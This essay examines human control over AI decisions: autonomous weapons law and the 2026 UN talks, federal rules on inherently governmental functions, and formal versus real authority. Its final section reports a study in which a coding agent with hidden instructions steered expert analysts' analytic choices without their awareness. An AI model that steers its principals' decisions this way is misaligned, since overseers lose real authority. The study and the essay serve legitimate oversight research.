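Governments prefer other wordings to "meaningful human control". Britain uses "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, and the United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". Article 36 itself accepted "appropriate" or "necessary" as similar terms to "meaningful", in a briefing quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre. That flexibility helped keep governments in the discussion, but it also let them postpone the question of what a human must do.

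### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018). Liu and Xu explain that the conditions are based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an act if it came from a way of deciding that responds to good reasons and that they have made their own. The first condition, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, *tracing*, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

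Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy a rocket launcher on a farm road, wanting to stop the rockets without hurting civilians. Before the drone arrives, a school bus breaks down beside the launcher. If the drone breaks off the attack, it is tracking the commander's reasons. If it recognizes launchers by their shape and ignores everything around them, it fails the tracking condition, even if the commander pressed the button.

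Suppose that at dusk the drone mistakes irrigation equipment for launchers. An engineer at the manufacturer knows about the fault but regards strikes as the army's business, while the commander accepts responsibility for strikes but has never heard of the fault. Tracing fails because neither of them both understands the fault and accepts responsibility for the strikes. Briefing the commander properly could fix this.

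Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A drone that satisfied both could choose and attack targets by itself. Article 36's demand for a positive human action would rule this out. The two accounts agree that pressing a button is not enough, and Article 36 (2015) told British members of Parliament that control requires more than pressing one when a computer prompts it. Better AI would make tracking easier, because the drone would detect more of what matters to the commander. But it could make tracing harder if fewer people understood how the drone reached its decisions.

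The same conditions apply to a company. Suppose AI agents run an electricity supplier, and one of them cuts off a household that owes $600, where a child depends on a ventilator. The owner wants to recover debts, but not from people who need power to stay alive. An agent that looks only at the debt fails the tracking condition. One that checks a medical register first, and restores the power when a parent calls, may meet it. But if the owner cared only about money, an agent could follow the owner's reasons and still kill the child. A rule for electricity companies would therefore have to specify which reasons count, such as the customer's safety.

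Tracing would require more than a signed statement from the owner accepting responsibility. Someone at the company would have to know, for instance, that the medical register is updated only once a month, so the agent has no record of a ventilator that arrived last week.

### Accuracy, dignity and responsibility

The simplest argument against autonomous weapons is that they make mistakes. They may confuse a farmer's shovel with a rifle, or miss a soldier's attempt to surrender. This argument is about capability, so it weakens as the machines improve.

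Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have power over human life and death. This argument would still apply if machines improved. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012) that killing can be legitimate only if a human has considered the reasons for it. On this view, killing someone by machine treats that person as an object to sort. Some philosophers say much the same of automated dismissal, where far less is at stake.

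One difficulty for the dignity argument is that people already kill without considering their victims as individuals. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates without considering who is there, and landmines explode under whoever triggers them. Defenders of the argument can reply that someone chose to fire the shells and could have refused, but someone also chooses to launch an autonomous weapon. Defenders must therefore either condemn much of ordinary warfare or explain why a general decision to fire is enough for artillery but not for a drone.

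In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths. Suppose a weapon that learns from experience kills soldiers who have surrendered. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that the weapon could act unpredictably, or the commander, who did not order the killing and could not have foreseen it. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. This leaves what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, and Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

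Sparrow's argument is weakest where it says the commander cannot fairly be held responsible. Someone who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon near people can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk, as the owner of a dangerous dog can. The argument works better for a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon. Tracing is one way to close this gap in responsibility, because it forbids using a system until somebody understands it well enough to be held responsible for it. This limits deployment but does not require a human to decide on every shot.

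### Arkin's reply

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines may eventually fight more humanely than soldiers. In "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010), he points out that a robot feels no fear or desire for revenge and can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, because it need not protect itself. He cites a US Army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Arkin argues that armies should prefer a machine if it would kill fewer civilians. He has supported a moratorium on such machines until they reach that standard, but not a permanent ban.

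An army could get much of the benefit of autonomous weapons without letting software decide when to fire. If software is good at recognizing civilians, it could block a soldier's shot at them, but only the soldier could choose to fire. This would not help where communications fail or an attack comes too fast for a person to react.

Another objection to Arkin's comparison is that safer strikes may lead to more strikes. Suppose human crews carry out 100 strikes and wrongly kill civilians in 10, while machines would do so in 4 of every 100. If machines carried out the same 100 strikes, six fewer would be wrongful. But if machines are so cheap that the army carries out 400 strikes, 16 will be wrongful. Arkin's comparison holds only if the number of strikes stays roughly the same.

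Heyns and Asaro would answer that a low error rate cannot make it right for a machine to decide to kill. That position is hard to defend to the civilians who would survive under Arkin's proposal. Someone in a bombarded town would probably choose the weapon less likely to kill them, whoever or whatever aimed it. But greater accuracy does not protect the person being targeted. The dignity argument is therefore more convincing when applied to people an army deliberately targets than to bystanders.

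The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) similarly recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature. Under these rules, an autonomous weapon could shoot down a missile but could not target a soldier, however accurately it could recognize one.

### The UN talks of 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising these elements, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable,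 that users consider ethics, and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack.

Such a review would be demanding but possible. The *Post* had earlier reported that a chatbot made by Anthropic helped American forces pick out almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If a person spent 15 minutes on each target, the reviews would take about 250 hours, or ten or eleven people working for the full 24 hours.

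The text still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. That treats control as a means of obeying the law, so the case for control would weaken if machines obeyed the law better on their own. An earlier draft, from March, gave a more durable reason by saying that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed that wording. Human Rights Watch complained that the September revision also narrowed the legal basis from international law in general to the law of war. That narrowing matters to the dignity argument, which relies heavily on human rights.

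In November the parties met to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. More than 100 states wanted binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes *The Guardian*. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) records how the proposed mandate shrank over the week.

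| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

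The conference adopted the final version before dawn on 21 November. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, though it was Russia that rejected the word "negotiate". The mandate does not reserve any decisions for humans, and any party can later veto a binding rule. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997, but the main military powers might not join.

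### American policy and nuclear weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Most of these rules guard against failure, so the directive reserves decisions for humans mainly because of concerns about the weapons' capability.

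Several of the provisions that American diplomats struck from the UN text resembled parts of this directive, as Tan (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A government may accept a rule for its own forces and still refuse to let other countries hold it to that rule. The directive may also change, since President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it within 90 days. By late September the government had not published a new version.

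In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and does not cover the software that warns leaders of an attack or proposes a response. The White House's summary gave no reason for the commitment, but there are both practical and political ones. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. Better sensors would reduce that danger, but leaders would still need political authority, as well as accurate information, to decide whether to answer a real attack by killing millions of people.

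### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 a dispute over two contract clauses raised the question of which humans should control military AI. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on 24 February that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused two days later.

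Anthropic said in its statement that it wanted the weapons clause because today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It said such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence and offered to help make the systems more reliable. According to Briefly's *Anthropic to Pentagon*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company's objection to mass surveillance rested more on democratic values, so more reliable AI would not resolve it.

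The Pentagon's position was closer to a claim of right. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the two sides were arguing mostly about who could set the limits. Thayer (2026) sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier whose product is critical to a mission should not control its lawful military uses. But the right to decide how an army fights does not include a right to a particular supplier's help. Even Thayer, who writes for the conservative America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

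Besides finding another supplier, the government designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence for these measures "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and set the designation aside in August.

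A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block military functions, which is a doubt about whether the supplier can be trusted. Neither ruling established whether a machine may decide to kill. If the public wants to forbid that, its legislature can do so with more authority than a supplier's contract.

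### From one weapon to many agents

Meaningful human control began as a requirement for single attacks by identifiable weapons, but even in war, attacks fit that description less and less. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the definition the UN experts adopted in September covers any "combination" of weapons and technology operating together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another system confirm it and a third attack it. These roles may change from one strike to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon.

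The electricity supplier could have the same problem. One agent calculates debts, another keeps the medical register, and a third switches off the meters on a list of addresses. If the register never reaches the agent that controls the meters, the child still loses power, and the company fails the tracking condition even though all three agents may have done their jobs correctly. Tracing becomes harder too, because someone would have to understand how the agents interact, even if they reorganize their work every week. The company could solve part of this by sending every disconnection through one fixed check, which a manager could understand and answer for without following everything else.

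Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, military commanders are liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The subordinates are also liable, and can refuse an unlawful order. If AI agents replace the subordinates, the commander is the only person left to blame and may also be the only one able to object.

The demand for human control over each "individual attack" fits companies less well than militaries. A supplier can ruin a customer through hundreds of small price rises, none of which resembles an attack, and the supplier could not function if a person had to approve each one. The demand makes more sense for the few decisions that are sudden, serious and hard to reverse, such as cutting off supply to a home in winter.

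### Whose claim it is

If people have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision, it belongs to those in danger, who are often foreigners, so the attacking state cannot waive it for them. Civilians might waive it in return for a lower risk of death, but armies have no practical way to ask them. The authority to go to war or use nuclear weapons belongs instead to a public and those who govern on its behalf. Anthropic holds neither that right nor that authority, though it may choose what to sell.

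These rules would leave humans with different amounts of control. Article 36 wanted a person to decide on each attack, whereas the clause deleted from the UN text would have required only a review of AI-selected targets. The American directive lets a commander set the limits within which a weapon selects its own targets. The US-China statement keeps the whole decision to use nuclear weapons with humans.

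If machines became better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, accuracy would be a reason to use them. Someone would still have to answer for deploying them, which supports human control over deployment more than over each shot. Under the dignity argument, humans would make every decision to kill a person, but more civilians would die, and defenders of the argument would have to justify those deaths. The case for reserving nuclear decisions for humans depends least on how well machines perform, because even a perfect forecast of a nuclear war would not give a machine the authority to start one.

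## Functions the US government may not contract out

The US government already reserves some decisions for its own officials because those decisions carry the government's authority. It buys engineering, research and advice from private firms, which often know more about the work than the officials who hire them. But even a highly skilled firm may not award a federal contract, decide what a regulation requires or set foreign policy. American law calls these tasks *inherently governmental functions*.

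Government Executive's *Contracting* (2001) traces the definition to a 1966 budget circular. Congress adopted it in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998, which defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. That wording is nearly circular, but the Act adds that the term covers work requiring discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government. Such work may bind the United States or significantly affect a private person's life, liberty or property. The term does not normally cover giving advice or running a cafeteria.

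### Two tests and a list

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), part of the White House budget office, issued *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), which explains how to apply the definition. A function is inherently governmental if it meets either of two tests.

1. *The nature of the function.* Work that exercises the sovereign powers of the United States belongs to its employees, even if it leaves them no discretion. Examples are arresting someone and sentencing a convicted person to prison.
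2. *The exercise of discretion.* Work qualifies if it commits the government to one of several possible courses of action, unless existing rules already set a range of acceptable decisions and subject the choice to meaningful oversight by officials.

Suppose an agency wants to sell 200 old trucks. It may hire a dealer to bargain with buyers and sell each truck for between $8,000 and $12,000, but an official must decide that the government can spare the trucks. The price range works like the $30 refund limit that an owner could set for Skyfall's AI agents.

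OFPP also listed examples, and separated the reserved part of a task from the support that a contractor may provide.

| Task | Federal employees must | A contractor may |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Set priorities | Model workloads and study efficiency |
| Regulation | Determine the content | Draft documents and analyse options |
| Hiring | Interview and select | Screen résumés |
| Buying | Judge whether prices are reasonable and award the contract | Write a technical evaluation |

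Andon Labs' AI agent in Stockholm interviewed applicants for a barista job by phone. A contractor may not interview applicants for a US federal job, even one that junior.

OFPP's main reason for these limits was that people who answer to the President and are bound by federal conduct laws should make decisions of significant public interest. A firm cannot meet that condition by being more capable. OFPP's second reason was that contractors may not be motivated solely by the public interest. Some commenters on the draft wanted a test based on this concern, which would reserve any function where weak control over an outsider would create serious risks. OFPP agreed that risk was an underlying factor but rejected this approach, partly because it expected the test to reserve much the same functions. The nature test does not require evidence of risk, so a security firm with a perfect record still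 may not make federal arrests.

### Critical functions

An agency could obey all these rules and still lose control. For example, an office's engineers might retire one by one until a single official signs cost estimates that a contractor writes. The official has the authority to reject an estimate but no longer knows enough to do so. OFPP called this kind of approval a "rubber stamp" because the official depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot weigh alternatives.

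OFPP addressed this with a separate category, the *critical function*, which an agency needs to carry out and keep control of its mission. One of its examples is analysing which tax laws burden taxpayers most, for the office that represents taxpayers inside the tax agency. Contractors may do critical work, but the agency must employ enough people with the expertise to understand what it needs, devise alternatives and manage the results. These employees must also be able to continue the work themselves or through another firm if the contractor fails.

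OFPP set no minimum number of staff, because the right number depends on the agency. But it required agencies to give their own employees enough of the work to build skills and retain knowledge. This requirement is the most useful part of the remedy, because an engineer who only reads other people's estimates will gradually forget how to make one.

About 30,000 people signed a form letter asking OFPP to reserve critical functions entirely for federal employees, but OFPP refused. An agency that has enough expertise to stay in control may decide who does the rest of the work based on cost. The rule for critical functions is therefore not itself a right, but it protects one by keeping officials able to use the authority that the first rule gives them.

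### The Coast Guard's patrol boats

The Coast Guard learned the value of in-house knowledge from Deepwater, a programme to replace its ships and aircraft. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to design the new fleet, manage the programme and supply much of the equipment. The Coast Guard still issued the orders, but it had too few people to challenge the firms' choices. Contractors lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet, and the hulls buckled. The Coast Guard withdrew the boats in 2006, after spending nearly $100 million on them. The next year it began managing the programme itself, and its commandant, Thad Allen, admitted that it had relied too much on contractors to do the government's work.

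The buckled hulls are evidence of poor oversight, which is a capability problem. Even if the boats had been excellent, people could still have objected that two arms companies were largely choosing the Coast Guard's fleet.

The problem was wider than one programme. In March 2009 President Obama wrote in a memorandum that the line between governmental and commercial work had become blurred, and that contractors might be performing inherently governmental functions as a result. OFPP responded with its letter, which added combat to the list of reserved functions, and promised to work on matching changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. But fourteen years after the letter, the revised FAR text in Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025) still omits combat. It also lets contractors vote on the boards that evaluate bids, whereas OFPP's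 letter would allow them only as non-voting members.

Outsiders can do little about such gaps. OFPP wrote that its letter gives nobody a right to sue. Even if a court found a function inherently governmental under the Constitution, the executive might still be able to contract it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*.

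### Applying the rule to AI

Federal agencies now use AI for much of the work they might once have given to contractors. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than a year earlier, according to a Brookings review quoted by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. Buying offices are interested in AI because they receive more proposals, and more complex ones, while their staff are overstretched, according to the Baroni Center's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026).

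US Special Operations Command applied the same rule to AI tools. The law firm Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes the command's notice to bidders, which said AI might summarize their proposals and highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks. Officials would make every final judgment, and the government would not delegate "decision-making authority to any AI tool". OFPP divides the work the same way for contractors, who may write technical evaluations. Burr & Forman objects that in many competitions, strengths, weaknesses and risks are essentially the whole basis for choosing a winner. The command also does not save the tool's reports, so a losing bidder would struggle to find out how much the officials had added. In a case decided in January 2026, another bidder complained that AI had evaluated its proposal, then dropped the argument,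 apparently for lack of information.

SweetREX, a tool described in James Goodwin and Arvind Salem's *FAR from the APA* (Notice & Comment), came closer to taking over a reserved function. The Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up to cut spending and regulation, used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. Staff could disagree with the tool's recommendations, but they had to justify any disagreement in writing, while agreeing took no extra effort. OFPP wanted final decisions to reflect officials' independent conclusions, and a rule that presumes the tool is right works against that.

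It is unclear whether the ban on contracting out covers software. The FAR forbids using contracts to perform inherently governmental functions, but the rule applies to contracts for services, and an agency might buy an AI system as a product. In June 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed moving the rule to the part on service contracts, as a "service-specific requirement", according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The move may only be meant to reorganize the FAR, but it would make the rule harder to apply to software.

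Cary Coglianese and David Lehr gave a reason not to extend it in "Regulating by Robot" (2017). Courts distrust delegation to private parties partly because those parties have interests of their own, whereas an algorithm is built to meet the objective that officials set. This argument is persuasive for a formula that an agency writes itself, but less so for a commercial model, whose developer made many choices that the agency cannot inspect. Goodwin and Salem point out that agencies usually buy AI under rules for commercial goods, under which the government, like any other customer, has little power to demand details of a model's training. They would have agencies negotiate for those details, which would help officials judge the model but would not make the model an official.

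The budget office's own guidance on AI, by contrast, consists mostly of precautions against bad decisions. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, issued in April 2025, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, this means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects. Agencies must test such systems, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer may waive these requirements in some circumstances. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued in December 2025, still referred agencies to this guidance. The requirements allow AI to supply the main basis for a binding decision, and do not first address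 whether only an official may make that decision.

### The reserve of humanity in Spain and Italy

European scholars have discussed that question using the term *reserve of humanity*, which means the set of public decisions that the law does not allow to be fully automated. Juli Ponce Solé, a law professor in Barcelona, brought the phrase into the Spanish debate on AI in 2019. In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, Ponce Solé (2024) would let AI advise officials but ban fully automated decisions wherever an official has discretion, unless a statute expressly allows them and justifies the exception.

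German law similarly lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. If a town gives a parking permit to every resident who owns a car, software could issue the permits if a statute allowed it. Software could not decide whether to close a street for a festival, because that requires discretion.

Ponce Solé compares the reserve to Spain's rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers. That rule depends more on their protected status, which helps them resist political pressure, than on their skill. But his main argument is that good administration requires empathy with the people a decision affects and *abduction*, the ability to form a plausible guess from incomplete facts, and that machines lack both. He said that "machines are psychopaths, they have no empathy" in an interview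 on the page for LUMSA's *The European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation 2024*.

These reasons concern what machines can do, so he limits his conclusion to current technology and allows that machines might one day acquire empathy. The point about abduction has already weakened, since AI agents now propose and test hypotheses in research. He also cites two other Spanish scholars, Gamero and Huergo, who see no objection in principle to automating discretion. Gamero argues that the law grants discretion so that a decision can fit the circumstances, and that an algorithm may sometimes achieve the best fit. Pedraza Córdoba, in *Reserva de humanidad y administraciones públicas*, treats the reserve as only one of several ways to divide decisions between people and machines.

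Ponce Solé's more durable argument is that elected legislators, rather than officials or suppliers, should set the limits of automation. He sums it up as "No Automation Without Representation", adapting a slogan from the American Revolution. Better software would not weaken this argument, but the right it gives the public is to decide whether to automate, which is different from a right to have a human decide every case.

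Italian law puts more weight on responsibility. In 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, considered software that had assigned teachers to schools. It required that a person be able to check, confirm or overturn an automated decision. Giovanni Gallone, an administrative judge, developed the idea in *Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative* (2023) and sought a basis for it in the Italian constitution, which places duties on holders of public office. A 2025 statute now limits AI in public bodies to a supporting role and makes a person solely responsible for each decision. An empathetic machine would satisfy much of Ponce Solé's argument but would not meet the Italian requirement.

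### What a private company can borrow

The bookshop owner governs nobody and needs no mandate from voters, so the public's claim gives the owner no reason to keep decisions from an AI agent. A company that runs a prison under contract is different because its power over prisoners comes from the state. OFPP lets contractors detain prisoners but not sentence them. The same limit should apply to any AI agents the company uses, since the company cannot pass on a power that the state may not give it.

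The rule on critical functions is more useful to the bookshop, which could become so dependent on its agent that it couldn't replace it. To prevent that, the owner could have an employee order the children's books by hand, keep supplier records outside the agent's system and practice running the shop without the agent for a week each year. These steps would make the shop less efficient, and an owner could reasonably skip them to save money, because the shop is the owner's to risk. An agency head has less freedom, since the money and the mission belong to the public.

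### The public as principal

Inherently governmental decisions belong to the public, which acts through Congress, the President and the officials who answer to them. Those officials cannot contract the decisions out for convenience. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency may normally delegate decisions to its own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorized it. The court worried that delegating to outsiders would make it less clear who was accountable. In Hohfeld's terms, the agency has a disability, meaning it lacks the legal power to delegate to outsiders, as well as a duty not to. Congress can remove the disability, and has, for example, authorized private firms to collect some public debts.

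The official must make the decision. Others may draft and recommend, much as managers do for a corporate board, but being able to veto a single finished proposal is not enough if the official cannot work out an alternative.

An AI that outperformed every official would remove Ponce Solé's main objection and the need for many of OMB's precautions. It would not change the reason a brilliant contractor may not set federal policy. Legislators could still let software apply rules that leave no discretion, as Germany does, and could extend that permission as they came to trust the software. They would need to keep the power to withdraw the permission, and enough people who understood the work to make withdrawal possible.

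## Whether a person who holds a decision actually makes it

The Coast Guard signed the orders for ships that its contractors had largely chosen, so it had formal authority while they had much of the real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how different people can end up holding the two kinds of authority even when nobody breaks a rule. The paper is about human bosses and subordinates, but most of its reasoning also applies to a person who supervises an AI agent.

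### A model of formal and real authority

A principal hires an agent to find a project. Several projects look alike at first, and some would do real damage, so nobody would pick one without knowing more. The best project for the principal would bring a gain of B. The agent may prefer another, perhaps because it is easier. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gains αB on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. When α = 1, the principal gains as much from the agent's favourite as from their own.

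The decision then takes four steps.

1. The principal investigates, and learns what every project would bring with probability E. Raising E costs effort, written g(E).
2. The agent also investigates, and learns the same with probability e.
3. An informed agent recommends its favourite.
4. An informed principal ignores the recommendation and picks the project that is best for the principal. An uninformed one accepts it, because αB is better than nothing. If neither knows anything, nothing happens.

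The principal can therefore expect EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E). The first term is the expected gain from finding the best choice without the agent, the second is the expected gain from going along with the agent, and the third is the cost of investigating. A successful investigation brings B, but trusting the agent would have brought αeB on average. So the principal investigates only until the marginal cost, g′(E), equals the difference, (1 − αe)B. This means the principal investigates less when the agent is more capable or has interests closer to the principal's own.

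Suppose the bookshop's owner wants a new line of goods, and the best one would bring in B = $10,000. If investigating costs BE²/2, then E = 1 − αe. The table compares a weak agent with a strong one when α is 0.9.

| | Weak agent (e = 0.2) | Strong agent (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is informed and decides | 82% | 14.5% |
| Agent effectively decides | 4% | 81% |
| Neither knows, so nothing changes | 14% | 4% |
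| Owner's expected gain, less the cost of investigating | $5,162 | $8,655 |

The owner may refuse anything in both columns, but in the second makes far fewer of the decisions and is about $3,500 better off. An owner who had the strong agent but investigated as thoroughly as before would expect only $6,377. In this model, a sensible person with a good adviser rubber-stamps, so telling people to be more diligent will do little to prevent it.

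### What changes when the agent is an AI

Human subordinates look harder for good projects when they expect the boss not to overrule them, so a boss's loss of control has a benefit. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm can even gain from keeping its bosses overloaded. An AI agent presumably searches just as hard however closely someone checks it, so that benefit disappears. Giving decisions to an AI may instead reduce the human's effort. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) describes a model in which a firm keeps decisions from an AI that performs better, because people put less effort into judging when they no longer decide.

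A bigger difference concerns α, which Aghion and Tirole treat as known and positive. The owner of a bookshop may know from years of work together that a manager is loyal, but has much less evidence about a new AI model. If the owner believes that α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, the owner will still investigate too little and the strong agent will decide 81% of the time. The expected gain will be $3,782, compared with $5,406 for an owner who knew the true α and so investigated far more. Disappointing profits might eventually reveal the error, but only to someone with an idea of what the better choice would have earned.

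*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes that an organization learn from such evidence by blending the AI's recommendation with one from a separate, validated process, and shifting the weight between them as the AI's record grows. In simulations this did better than five simpler policies, except when the AI was persistently poor, where simply discounting its advice worked best. The method needs an independent recommendation, which an owner who has stopped investigating no longer has. It also needs results that can be scored, and there is no outside standard for scoring the choice of a shop's purpose.

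An agent's good record on one kind of decision may also be misleading about another. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes agents built to answer as particular people would on questions such as limits on charging. The agents matched people less well where human opinion was more divided, and they never answered "neither", although people sometimes did. An agent trusted for how it orders stock could therefore have a much lower α on a contested question about what the shop is for.

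Finally, the principal in the model either knows what each project would bring or knows nothing, and a principal who knows is free of the agent's influence. A real owner may have learned most of the facts from the agent, and so can feel fully informed, weigh the options carefully and still choose what the agent prefers.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts make their own choices when an AI agent helps them. They asked 50 data analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board would expand the programme if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 65% of the analysts had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed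 a test on working out cause and effect from data. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to make four choices on which experts could reasonably differ.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes before and after farms joined | Compare farms directly, with statistical adjustments |
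| Farms covered | Those that joined the programme | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger farms count more |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position.

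On the four choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time. A coin flip had decided which side the agent took, so they would have agreed with it about half the time if it had had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side were only partly protected from this influence. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them.

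The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the analysts based that recommendation on an estimate that their earlier choices had already shaped. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

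Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The study compared agents that favoured opposite options, and no group worked with a neutral agent. The comparison measures the agent's influence but doesn't show what each analyst would have chosen alone. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. According to 新智元, these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may also have differed from the others in skill. But if the agent caused even part of the gap, the analysts who listened to it were sensible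 to do so, much like the owner with the strong agent.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers registered their plan for analysing the data only after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task had fairly low stakes and little to do with values, and suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about. Herdağdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had convinced the analysts or they had just gone along with it. Since both options were defensible, an analyst with no preference lost nothing by taking the agent's choice.

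The cooperative could still have lost its say in what productivity meant. Its board had not defined the term, and the two measures suit different aims, since one rewards growing more on the same land and the other rewards spending less. If anyone had a right to choose between them, the cooperative did. Instead, a coin toss usually decided the matter, by way of an agent and then an analyst, and a board that read only the recommendation would not have known there was a choice.

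Outside an experiment, an agent's leanings come from its training or from the standing instructions a company gives it. Lasser points out that whoever writes those instructions could steer a large organization's decisions in a predictable direction. Real authority may therefore pass to the developer or head office, who would exercise it through the agent. Many teams using the same model could also reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement.

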